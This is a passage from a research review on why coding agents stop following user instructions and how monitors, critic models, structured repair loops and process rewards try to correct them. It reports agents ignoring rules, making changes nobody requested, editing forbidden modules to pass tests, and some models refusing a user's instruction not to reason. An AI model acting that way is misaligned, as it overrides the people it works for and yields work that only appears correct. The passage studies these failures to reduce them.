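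A fainter trace of the prompt does not by itself show that a model will disobey it. When Xiang tested obedience over several turns, boosting attention to the instruction tended to help, but a constant boost helped as much as one that grew with the conversation. The benefit therefore came from extra attention in general, not from correcting for length. Xiang also found that attention weights are a poor guide to influence, because trained models put much of their attention on tokens that carry no information about the prompt. This weakens the earlier evidence from LLaMA2.

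*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) directly tests how well models obey rules at different session lengths. In a scripted debugging session, each model read a file with eight formatting rules at the second turn. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long incident report, which software checked against the rules. The table shows how often four models obeyed the rule against bullet points. Nearly every figure is based on 30 runs.

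| Turn of the report | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 37% | 43% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 30% | 43% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

Obedience fell steadily in two models, fluctuated in Nemotron, and stayed perfect in Gemma. Obedience can therefore decline a lot over a long session, but it doesn't always.

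Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist, and attributes this to diluted attention, but did not measure attention. The results for individual rules fit this pattern less well. Most of the other prohibitions held up well, including bans on the word "however" and on the first person, and Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth.

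Another part of the experiment provides evidence against the explanation that added length alone dilutes the instructions. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud tools to the context made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B break more rules. Neutral padding of similar length produced only 38% of that effect in Gemini and none in Llama, so the content of the added text mattered more than the amount.

Other 2026 results also show a decline without establishing its cause. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, models followed constraints less often as the conversation went on, even with a single constraint set in the first turn. When constraints were added or replaced, average performance dropped by 27% from the first turn to the last. Vague instructions could also produce apparent drift, but in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most models drifted about as much, or only slightly less,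 when the system prompt stated the goal more explicitly.

An example in *Drift No More?* (2025) fits the view that the model matters as much as the length of the conversation. GPT-4.1 kept to its constraints for four turns, while the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B exceeded its word limit on the second and third turns and recovered after one reminder. On McMillan's login task, coding agents' adherence to instructions did not decline within a session, so fading is at most part of the explanation for their failures.

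### A model's own errors lead to more errors

Language models learn to continue text to fit what came before. If the context contains several wrong answers, another wrong answer may fit best. By this account, an agent that has left out a required comment five times becomes more likely to leave it out a sixth time, even if the rule is still fully available to it. A series of bad patches could likewise make another bad patch more likely.

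To test this, researchers have to separate the number of errors in the context from its length, since both grow during a session. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) did so with a deliberately simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of words, each with a number attached. At each turn, it received one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total.

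All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model stayed 99% accurate on each turn, half of its runs would still be error-free after 68 turns. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, fell below half within 15 turns. Its accuracy on single turns also declined, so the small initial error rate could not explain the result.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. In one version every earlier answer was correct, and in others a chosen share was wrong. They compared the model's accuracy at turn 100, when the context was equally long in every version. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the total should have been 40 but the model had written 45, and the next word was worth 10, 55 counted as correct.

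Even with a fully correct history, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 showed almost none of this loss. But the models, including the very large ones, did worse as the researchers inserted more errors into the history, an effect they call "self-conditioning". Because the researchers controlled the errors, this is direct evidence that the errors caused the drop in accuracy, at least on this task.

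The main evidence against applying this explanation to current agents comes from the same paper. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling other models to reason step by step did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning trained the Qwen3 models to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possibility is that these models did not have access to their reasoning from earlier turns, and so treated each turn as a new problem.

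Most coding agents now use reasoning models, but an agent usually can't treat each step as a new problem, because the files it has to read contain its earlier edits and it may need to build on them. Old errors could therefore affect new work, though this is conjecture for the strongest 2026 models. The closest coding evidence is Verma's finding that small models did better when they started fresh than when they could see their failed program.

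Removing old turns also helped in the adding task, where Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it was given only its most recent turns. This works because the task requires only the latest total, whereas removing a coding agent's old turns might remove a rule or an important fact about the project. Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing.

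Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in existing annotations of failed agent runs. They estimate that failures resembling it made up about 20% of all failures in GAIA (a benchmark for general assistants), 33% in WebShop (an online shopping test), and 48% in ALFWorld (a simulated household). These figures show only a correlation. An agent may repeat an action because the first failure influenced it, or because it misunderstood the task both times.

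Self-conditioning could also explain some of Gamage's results. Once a reply breaks a rule by using a bullet list, that list stays in the context as an example to copy. A required opening such as "STATUS:" leaves a good example in the same way, which may be why the model kept following that requirement. Gamage acknowledges this problem. A test could replace the model's earlier replies with ones that follow every rule, as Sinha and colleagues did with correct totals. This would separate the effect of copying from any fading of the instruction's influence.

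### Models commit early and do not recover

An agent may settle on an interpretation before it has the facts, then fit everything it learns later into that interpretation. This differs from self-conditioning because one specific assumption persists, instead of errors in general becoming more common. If this explanation is right, a model should do worse when it receives the same information in stages than all at once.

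In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this with 600 tasks in six areas, including Python functions and database queries. They split each task into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One arithmetic problem began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later turns revealed that Jay needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the turn about melting will get three hours instead of the correct five.

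As a control, the researchers gave the models all the pieces in one message. If splitting the task had lost information, the models would have done badly in this test too. The table shows the results for Python functions.

| Model | Original task | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 97.1% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
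| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |

Across all 15 models and six areas, performance fell by 39% on average when models received the pieces of a task one at a time. This drop appeared even when the researchers split a task into only two pieces. When models received all the pieces in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance.

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. A model's score near the top of its range fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. So models could often still solve the task, but success depended much more on how the conversation happened to go. Removing most of the randomness from the model's output helped little, because a small difference in an early reply could still change the rest of the conversation.

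These results show that the staged conversation causes the loss, but not which part of it does. In a further test, the user repeated all the pieces in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's success on four kinds of task rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model reached 90.9% when it received the same pieces without the earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini reached 66.5% with the repeated message and 84.4% without the earlier conversation. Since the models had all the information in both cases, something in the earlier conversation was still lowering their success rates.

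The researchers attribute the loss in performance to models proposing complete answers too soon, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying on those answers. This fits the test results, but it is based on patterns in the conversations. The researchers did not test it by removing the early answers and leaving the rest in place. Self-conditioning could also contribute, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Reasoning protected Qwen3 from it in the adding task, whereas the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much here as the other models.

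Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the model is capable of the task but misjudges what the user wants. They report that a method based on this idea significantly reduced the loss. The two explanations can both apply to the same conversation. A model can misjudge the user's intent because the first message was vague, and then keep the mistaken answer after the user has clarified what they want.

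The experiment is only an analogy for debugging, because a coding agent often gets the whole request at the start but discovers the relevant code in stages. The replays by Wang and colleagues are more direct evidence, since agents usually repaired a defect once the researchers corrected the false claim behind it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises earlier research suggesting that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when told where it is. If so, the hard part for an agent is suspecting the early assumption at all.

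Laban and colleagues' models are all from 2025 or earlier. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gives a partial update, using tasks in which the right group of tools changes partway through. After a change to a new group, Claude Opus 4.8 used it but kept using others as well, so the right group's share was only 0.34. When the original group became right again, its share was 0.97. GPT-5.5 adapted to the new group in much the same way. These agents moved beyond their first choice but were slow to drop approaches that no longer applied. The figures for Opus 4.8 come from only six repetitions.

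### Training rewards test results more than obedience

Developers train many coding models with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the final result of each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the score depends only on tests, training does not directly favour a run that kept the rules over one that broke them.

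Suppose the score in the shop example depended only on the invoice test. Dividing by 100 in the formatter would earn the same reward as dividing in the invoice code, although the formatter edit breaks a rule and ruins the receipts. Adding a receipt test would penalise that edit, but an agent that fixed the invoice code and also tidied a comment in the forbidden module would still earn full marks. Better tests can therefore discourage local fixes, but the agent won't learn to follow the rules unless something also checks whether it did.

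If this account is right, changing the reward should change behaviour. The clearest test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding some only for passing tests and others for both passing tests and following the rules. Comparisons between existing models are weaker evidence because the models usually differ in many other ways.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested models on math problems with added user constraints. It found that training for reasoning often made models worse at following the constraints, and that longer reasoning did too. The training included reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't reward correct final answers, so that reward cannot be the only cause. Longer reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the answer, so the instruction's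 fading influence could contribute.

*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models follow rules about their own reasoning, such as its language, format or length. Even the best of the open models tested, which included GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell further on harder problems. This would be expected if training scored only the final answer. But an agent could ignore a rule about the format of its reasoning and still follow a rule about which files to edit.

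Two findings from coding agents give this account some support, but neither isolates the effect of the reward. The Laguna models broke rules before they had specific training on instructions, and broken rules make up a growing share of breakdowns in real sessions. The two papers on reasoning models tested models from 2025, and developers may since have added rewards for following instructions.

### Habits override the procedure in the prompt

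Training also gives a model habits, whatever the exact reward. If it has seen thousands of bug fixes that go straight from reading the code to editing it, it may still follow that sequence when the prompt prescribes another. Deviations caused by habit should appear as soon as the session begins, whereas those caused by fading instructions should get worse with time. Habit should also affect unusual instructions more than ordinary ones.

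*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes this in reasoning models that could follow the user's instructions but fell back on familiar patterns when the instructions were unusual. For example, given a simple card problem that resembled a well-known harder one, some models assumed that there were two cards and solved the harder version. A coding agent might similarly assume that a formatting function takes cents because most similar functions do.

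The best evidence from coding agents comes from changes to the instructions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the test and the patch in the plan, Devstral-small still wrote its test first. Huang and colleagues found that models followed rules less often when the rules went against their default behaviour. Neither study changed the models' training, so any claim about where these habits come from is still an inference.

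Reasoning models differ in how much they resist unusual instructions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 items that told them not to reason. Claude Opus 4.7 objected but completed the task in 17 cases, and refused the instruction and withheld the requested content in 8. GPT-5 objected but complied in 5 cases and refused in 16. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused once, and DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 3.3 70B never objected or refused. An objection followed by compliance isn't a deviation. The counts cover only open resistance, so they would miss a model that quietly ignored the instruction.

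GPT-5.5's slow switching in the set-shifting test had more to do with what had happened earlier in the session than with a preference for particular tools from training. When the researchers swapped the tool groups, the pattern depended on each group's role in the sequence of switches, not on which tools it contained.

A habit can still combine with the other causes. Many models tend to use bullet points in reports, which may be why the ban on them failed in Gamage's experiment while the ban on "however" mostly held. But a fixed habit would make compliance low from the start, so it can't by itself explain why Mistral Large 3's compliance fell from 73% to 20%.

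### Which failure each cause could explain

| Cause | Which failure it fits | Strongest evidence | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading instructions | Mainly instruction deviation | Intervention in very small models, correlation in larger ones | Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, for the correlation |
| Earlier errors | Both | Intervention on an adding task | Qwen3 and Kimi K2 |
| Early commitment | Mainly the local-fix trap | Intervention on how conversations reveal a task | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in a related test |
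| Rewards for passing tests | Both | Correlation between kinds of training and obedience | Open reasoning models from 2025 |
| Habits from training | Mainly instruction deviation | Intervention on the plan in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.7, in a related test |

Fading is a poor explanation for many local-fix traps because the missing fact was never in the context. The agent in the shop example never read the receipt code, so it could not have lost track of what that code sends to the formatter. Fading could still contribute if the agent had made a sound plan and then lost track of it during a long series of errors.

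Early commitment has the opposite limitation. It explains why the agent keeps adding conditions to the formatter after deciding that the formatter is at fault, but not why it edits a module when a rule forbids it. It can cause a deviation when the agent misreads the rule at the start, for example by taking "do not edit the formatting module" to cover only the module's public functions.

Habits explain the local-fix trap less directly. An agent may have learned to patch the line named in an error message, which would often lead it to patch the wrong layer. This is plausible, but the experiments on habits tested instructions and plans, not how agents choose which part of a program to repair.

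## Interventions that leave the agent in charge of the procedure

If an agent has lost track of an instruction or settled too early on a diagnosis, a second program can detect this and add a few sentences to the agent's context. The model still chooses every action and may ignore the added text. The simplest version is to repeat the plan every five steps, which helped all four models in the plan study. More complex systems try to tailor the advice to the specific mistake.

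### Corrections in production at Meta

*Wink*, released in February 2026, describes a system that Meta tested on a coding assistant used by thousands of its developers. The researchers began with sessions that users had marked "Dislike" and sorted the problems into three classes: specification drift, reasoning problems and tool-call failures. They then had language models classify about 42,800 trajectories from five weeks of ordinary use.

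| Class | What the agent did | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Specification drift | Made changes nobody requested | 6.62% |
| Reasoning problems | Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |
| Tool-call failures | Kept making faulty tool calls or ignored their errors | 14.02% |
| Any of these | | 29.2% |

These are shares of all trajectories, including those that drew no complaint, so they come closer to a true rate than the figures from pushback and bug reports. They are still approximate. The researchers required at least 80% precision, so up to a fifth of the detections could be false alarms, and they don't report how many cases the classifiers missed.

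Failure to follow instructions appeared in 18.69% of trajectories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.19% with the newer Opus 4.5, but loops rose from 2.18% to 3.59%.

During a session, a separate model reads the agent's trajectory every few steps, running in the background so the agent doesn't have to wait. If it detects a problem, it writes a short list of things to do and avoid, and the scaffold inserts the list into the conversation as a system reminder hidden from the user. In one session, the user had asked for a particular review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent started gathering the changes and reading the code itself. After a reminder with the correct tool and setting, it ran the review as requested.

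A judge model classified an agent as recovered if it stopped the misbehaviour and made progress in the 15 steps after a correction. By this measure, agents recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 trajectories with one correction. The rate was highest for reasoning problems (94.3%) and lowest for specification drift (87.8%). Among 5,360 trajectories with several corrections, the recovery rate was 79.1%.

These rates are weak evidence that the corrections worked, because they include no comparison with uncorrected agents. The researchers noticed that some agents had already recovered before a delayed correction arrived. False alarms would also tend to count as recoveries, since there was no misbehaviour to repeat. An agent that stops looping can still choose the wrong repair.

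In a better test, the detector ran on two random groups of trajectories, but only one group received corrections. The detector found misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks in the uncorrected group and 15.1% in the corrected group, a relative drop of almost a fifth.

Meta also ran a 15-day live test with corrections switched on for half the traffic. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often. These effects are statistically significant but small, partly because most sessions never needed a correction. The researchers don't say whether the token count includes tokens used by the detector, whether the finished code was better, or whether agents broke fewer rules.

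Ignoring the correction was the most common reason agents failed to recover (37% of a hand-labelled sample). Corrections for specification drift also led some agents to stop and ask the user what to do. The researchers consider the extra turns a drawback, although asking may be the right response for an agent that has strayed from its instructions.

### A small critic for a larger agent

The detector at Meta was a general-purpose model following a prompt. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead trained a critic model specifically to advise coding agents. The critic has 4 or 8 billion parameters, fewer than any of the six agents in the study.

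Every 5 or 10 steps, whether or not the agent is on track, the critic reads the task, the trajectory and its own earlier advice. It checks for 12 kinds of error, such as needless repetition or misunderstanding the problem, and adds its findings and a sentence or two of guidance to the agent's context. The critic's prompt forbids it to write code or suggest where in the code to look. Once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, the prompt also includes an instruction to favour submitting any finished work.

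Gandhi and colleagues first trained the critic to imitate Claude Opus 4.6's advice. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter version further on pairs of its own critiques, to favour the more correct and specific critique in each pair. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each agent solved.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
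| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

A second model adds computation and interrupts the agent, and either might help even if the advice is poor. The untrained critic is a good control because it also interrupts the agent and reminds it to submit. It made little difference to three agents and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success by 3.6 points. Training therefore accounts for most of the improvement in every agent except GLM-4.7-Flash. That agent submitted a patch in 36.0% of runs without a critic and 70.4% with the untrained one, so much of its gain came from finishing in time.

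With the trained critic, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose almost fivefold, but the model still looped. It repeated a command three times in a row in 94.4% of its runs, compared with 98.6% without a critic.

In one Django task, the critic did get an agent out of a local-fix trap. The agent kept using a command that inserted a method into a file, and each attempt left duplicate copies. The critic pointed out that the agent was repeating itself and that the tool was unsuitable, and told it to rewrite the file another way. Ten steps later, the agent submitted a correct patch.

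A critic can also be wrong. After the first stage of training, a judge model rated 18% of a sample of critiques as pointing in the wrong direction and 53% as sound but too vague. In another Django task, the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic told the agent to run a test that the agent had not set up. The agent stopped correcting its own work and submitted a corrupted file. In a third task, the trained critic intervened 13 times, often with similar advice, and the agent stopped acting on it. The critic also sometimes broke its own rules, such as by naming the file and line of a suspected bug.

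Advice can become so specific that the adviser is doing the task. With Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of tasks with general advice and 40.6% when Opus could suggest exact commands and code. In a sample of 50 tasks, Qwen copied more than 30% of its final patch from the advice in 23 cases when the advice was detailed and in one case when it was general. The higher score therefore partly measures Opus's ability to solve the tasks.

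With general advice, Opus also raised the cost of a Qwen3-32B run from $0.05 to about $0.27. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic lowered the cost for Qwen3-Next-80B from $0.08 to $0.03 because the agent needed fewer steps.

The agents in this study were weak by late-2026 standards. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou et al., 2026) lists a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark. A small critic may help an agent at that level much less.

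### Choosing between a new plan and a code change

Advice to try something else doesn't tell an agent how far back to go. The A* program needed only a code correction, but a local-fix trap often calls for a new plan. Doan, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *CollabCoder*, made this choice an explicit step in a repair loop for programming puzzles. Software fixes the order of the steps, but the model's judgement determines what to repair:

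1. The model writes a plan and a program, and software runs the program on sample tests.
2. If a test fails, the model writes three analyses. They cover whether the plan is wrong, whether the code has a bug assuming the plan is right, and whether the problem, plan and code match.
3. The model scores two options, changing the plan and changing the code. For each analysis, it gives a confidence score for how strongly that analysis supports the option, and an agreement score for how well the other analyses fit with it. All scores run from 0 to 1.
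4. Software multiplies each confidence score by its agreement score and a fixed weight, adds up the results, and picks the option with the higher total.
5. The model updates a running note of what it has learned from earlier attempts. It then either revises the plan and writes new code from it, or keeps the plan and repairs the code.

In one of the paper's examples, the plan counted positions from 0 when the problem counted from 1. The scores below are invented to show how the calculation could work in such a case.

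| Analysis | Weight | Change the plan (confidence, agreement) | Change the code (confidence, agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.4 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Code | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| Match | 0.3 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The total for changing the plan is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. The total for changing the code is about 0.13, so the model revises the plan. In the real example, the system also revised the plan, then corrected the indexing in the code in the next round.

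A single model writes the analyses and scores for all three experts in the formula, so one misunderstanding can affect them all. In one task, the model had to regroup the items in a list of lists. It assumed that every inner list had exactly two items and wrote code that raised an error otherwise. The hidden tests included inner lists of three, and the model never revised its assumption in later rounds of debugging.

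To isolate the decision step, Doan and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always changed the code. Average success on two sets of short Python tasks and their extended versions fell from 82.5% to 77.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and from 76.3% to 72.0% for the smaller Seed-Coder-8B. This is fairly direct evidence that the option to change the plan helps. It doesn't show how often the model chose correctly, because nobody independently labelled the failures. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o mini changed the plan 231 times and the code 59 times, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B changed the plan 80 times and the code 169 times.

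Extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On 90 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4o mini solved 33 when it wrote 25 independent programs for each and submitted the one that passed the most sample tests. It solved 37 with up to 20 rounds of Reflexion, in which the model writes a note about each failure before retrying. CollabCoder solved 44 in five rounds, and it averaged about 12 model calls per contest problem. Its true advantage may be smaller, however, because six of the 44 came in the last round, and 44 was also the best result among the weightings the researchers tried on a 90-problem subset of the same benchmark.

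CollabCoder's advantage over CodeSIM, a rival system that does not revise its plan during debugging, was smaller with a stronger model. On 112 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4o mini solved 47 with CollabCoder and 41 with CodeSIM, while GPT-5.2 solved 73 with CollabCoder and 72 with CodeSIM. With GPT-5.2, CollabCoder still needed fewer calls per problem (9.7, compared with 13.1 for CodeSIM), so its main benefit for a strong model may be lower cost.

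### Diagnosis from execution traces

A failed test alone gives a model little evidence about what to repair. *TraceCoder* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also gives it a record of what happened inside the program. When a test fails, one model call adds print statements to the code, and software runs the code again. A second call reads the resulting trace and the record of earlier failed repairs, then writes a diagnosis and a repair plan. A third call changes the code.

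In a simple example, a function should return only positive numbers but also returns 0. The trace shows that 0 met the condition `x >= 0`, so the repair plan changes it to `x > 0`. Adding print statements could accidentally alter a program, but 381 of 382 correct programs still passed their tests afterwards.

The model call that changes the code must first evaluate the repair plan and then follow it closely. It may make small local corrections, such as fixing a variable name or a boundary condition, but may not contradict the plan's main strategy. This rule limits unrelated edits, but it could also hold the model to a wrong diagnosis. The model can still break the rule because it is only an instruction in the prompt. Ordinary software, rather than the model, handles rollback. It keeps the version that has passed the most tests and can return to it when a repair makes things worse, which guards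 against the loss of good code seen in other repair loops.

Huang, Ye and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on BigCodeBench.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 89.0% |
| No record of failed repairs | 86.8% |
| No rollback | 84.6% |
| No traces | 78.5% |
| No traces or separate diagnosis | 75.1% |
| No repair at all | 53.8% |

Retrying with ordinary test feedback accounts for about 21 of the 35 points between the first program and the full system. Traces add another 10.5 points, while a separate diagnosis without traces adds only 3.4. The model seems to benefit much more from new facts about the program than from thinking again about the facts it already had.

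On ClassEval, which asks for whole Python classes, the system used about 46,000 tokens per task, roughly 16 times as many as writing the program once. Gemini solved 82% of these tasks with the system, but 58% when it used the same number of tokens on independent attempts. A simpler repair loop without traces used about 53,000 tokens per task and solved 61%, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain on ClassEval. The size of the gain depends on the model and the task. With Qwen-Plus on BigCodeBench, the full system beat the simpler loop by only one point.

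These scores are also generous because the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to judge success. Doan and colleagues used a stricter check, with sample tests for debugging and hidden tests for scoring.

Neither system has been shown to work in a large repository. A puzzle has a short description and a program that fits in one prompt, but running code in a repository can produce enormous traces, and the cause of a bug can span several files. Huang, Ye and colleagues leave large repositories to future work.

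### Rewarding the process during training

Advice during a session doesn't change the model's habits. Reinforcement learning can, but if the only reward is for passing the final tests, every action in a run gets the same credit, so a pointless edit in a successful run is rewarded as much as the fix, and a useful search in a failed run gets no reward. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) addresses this with a reward model that scores intermediate steps against a rubric.

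Cui and colleagues calculate the extra reward from the run itself. For bug-fixing tasks, they give each state of the project a score, called its potential:

potential = 0.05 × N + 0.2 × V

V = F − 0.5 × B − 0.1 (if any working test has broken)

N measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found and read. F is the share of initially failing tests that now pass, and B is the share of initially passing tests that now fail. Each action earns the change in potential it causes, and earlier actions receive less of the credit. Breaking a test and then repairing it earns no net reward, which discourages the agent from creating problems to solve.

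Suppose the shop has one failing invoice test and ten passing tests, including one for receipts. Dividing by 100 in the formatter fixes the invoice test but breaks the receipt test, so V is 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85, and the edit earns a reward of 0.17. The correct edit to the invoice code earns 0.20. The difference is small, but only the correct edit also earns the much larger reward for passing every test at the end.

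The researchers trained the model on 1,952 Python tasks. The table compares the starting model with a version rewarded only for final results and a version also rewarded for progress.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per task on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| Final result only | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| Final result and progress | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

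Both kinds of training also penalised malformed tool calls. Rewarding progress added more than four points on each benchmark, and the agent needed about 30% fewer turns than with rewards for the final result alone. The model trained with *SWE-TRACE*'s rubric scored 60.5% and 36.6%. Weighting progress too heavily made results worse, possibly because it discouraged exploration. Measuring progress meant running the tests after every code change, but they ran in a parallel copy of the project and added only about two seconds of waiting per run.

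In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the model judge its own failed attempts. Given the reference patch, the model compares two attempts at a time and decides which made more useful progress. Better attempts receive a small bonus and worse ones a small penalty, but a failed attempt never scores higher than a successful one.

This raised Qwen3-14B's success on SWE-bench Verified from 31.0% to 33.2%, while random bonuses of the same size left it at 30.9%. Qwen3-32B improved by only 1.1 points, which is within the variation between evaluation runs. The agents' behaviour barely changed. For example, Qwen3-14B looked at a related file before its first edit in 74.8% of runs, up from 73.3%.

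Both methods reward better debugging, which may reduce local-fix traps, but neither rewards obeying a user's rules. In the shop example, Cui and colleagues' formula might also give the agent no credit for reading the receipt code, even though that code would have shown it what the formatter expects. This is because the relevant files can come from the reference patch, and the correct patch changes only the invoice code.

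## Interventions that take the procedure out of the agent's hands

An agent can ignore a reminder or a critic's advice. Developers can instead have ordinary software control the procedure. The software can release one step at a time, call the model only for particular jobs, or block actions that break a rule. One reason to do this is that an agent may handle the same request differently the second time.

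### Why the same request gives different runs

A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then usually picks a token partly at random, favouring those with high scores, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, it always picks the token with the highest score, which ought to produce the same text every time.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this tiny difference can change which one scores higher.

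Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this effect in a very small Qwen model by running the same texts alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), all where the two highest scores were nearly tied. Running the texts alone a second time changed none. If every token had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 400-token answer would have about a 53% chance of at least one change, and the model would generate the rest of the answer from a different context. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of processors can also change the output at temperature 0.

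One changed token in an agent's output can lead to a different command, a different tool result and then a different repair. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified by running three models in two scaffolds, ten times at each of two temperatures. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The best and worst success rates among ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation, and it lowered one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

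Some newer models vary less from run to run. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for building web applications, Claude Fable 5's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

### Same result, same path, prescribed path

Repeated runs can agree in their results without agreeing in how they got there. Two common measures cover results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, then:

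pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If every attempt at every task had an independent 34.4% chance of success, those last two figures would be 88% and 0.5%. The agent therefore solved some tasks reliably, some inconsistently, and others almost never.

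*AgentLens* (2026) shows how an average can hide scenarios that pass on some runs and fail on others. Over five identical runs of one agent, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But 16 of the 32 scenarios gave mixed results, while 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

Measuring whether two runs took the same path requires comparing their actions. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compares the names of the tools, in order:

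similarity = 1 − (changes needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

Suppose one run reads a file, runs the tests, edits the file and runs the tests again, while another skips the first test run. Removing one of the four actions in the longer sequence makes the two identical, so their similarity is 0.75.

Yagubyan ran six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times on each of 19 office tasks that required tool calls but no coding. The sequences of tools that agents called had an average similarity of 0.87 across runs. The inputs they gave to the tools overlapped less, averaging 0.69, but this variation made no detectable difference to success. Agents were correct in 90.2% of runs on the tasks where their tool sequences were most consistent and in 61.2% on the rest. A vague or difficult task could reduce both consistency and success, so this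 gap does not show that consistency causes success.

Agreement between runs, whether in the steps taken or the final patch, does not show that an agent followed its instructions. An agent that skips the required reproduction test and makes the same edit in ten runs deviates from the procedure the same way every time. Another agent could follow the whole plan each time and write ten different patches. Comparing a single run with the written procedure is enough to check whether the agent followed it in that run.

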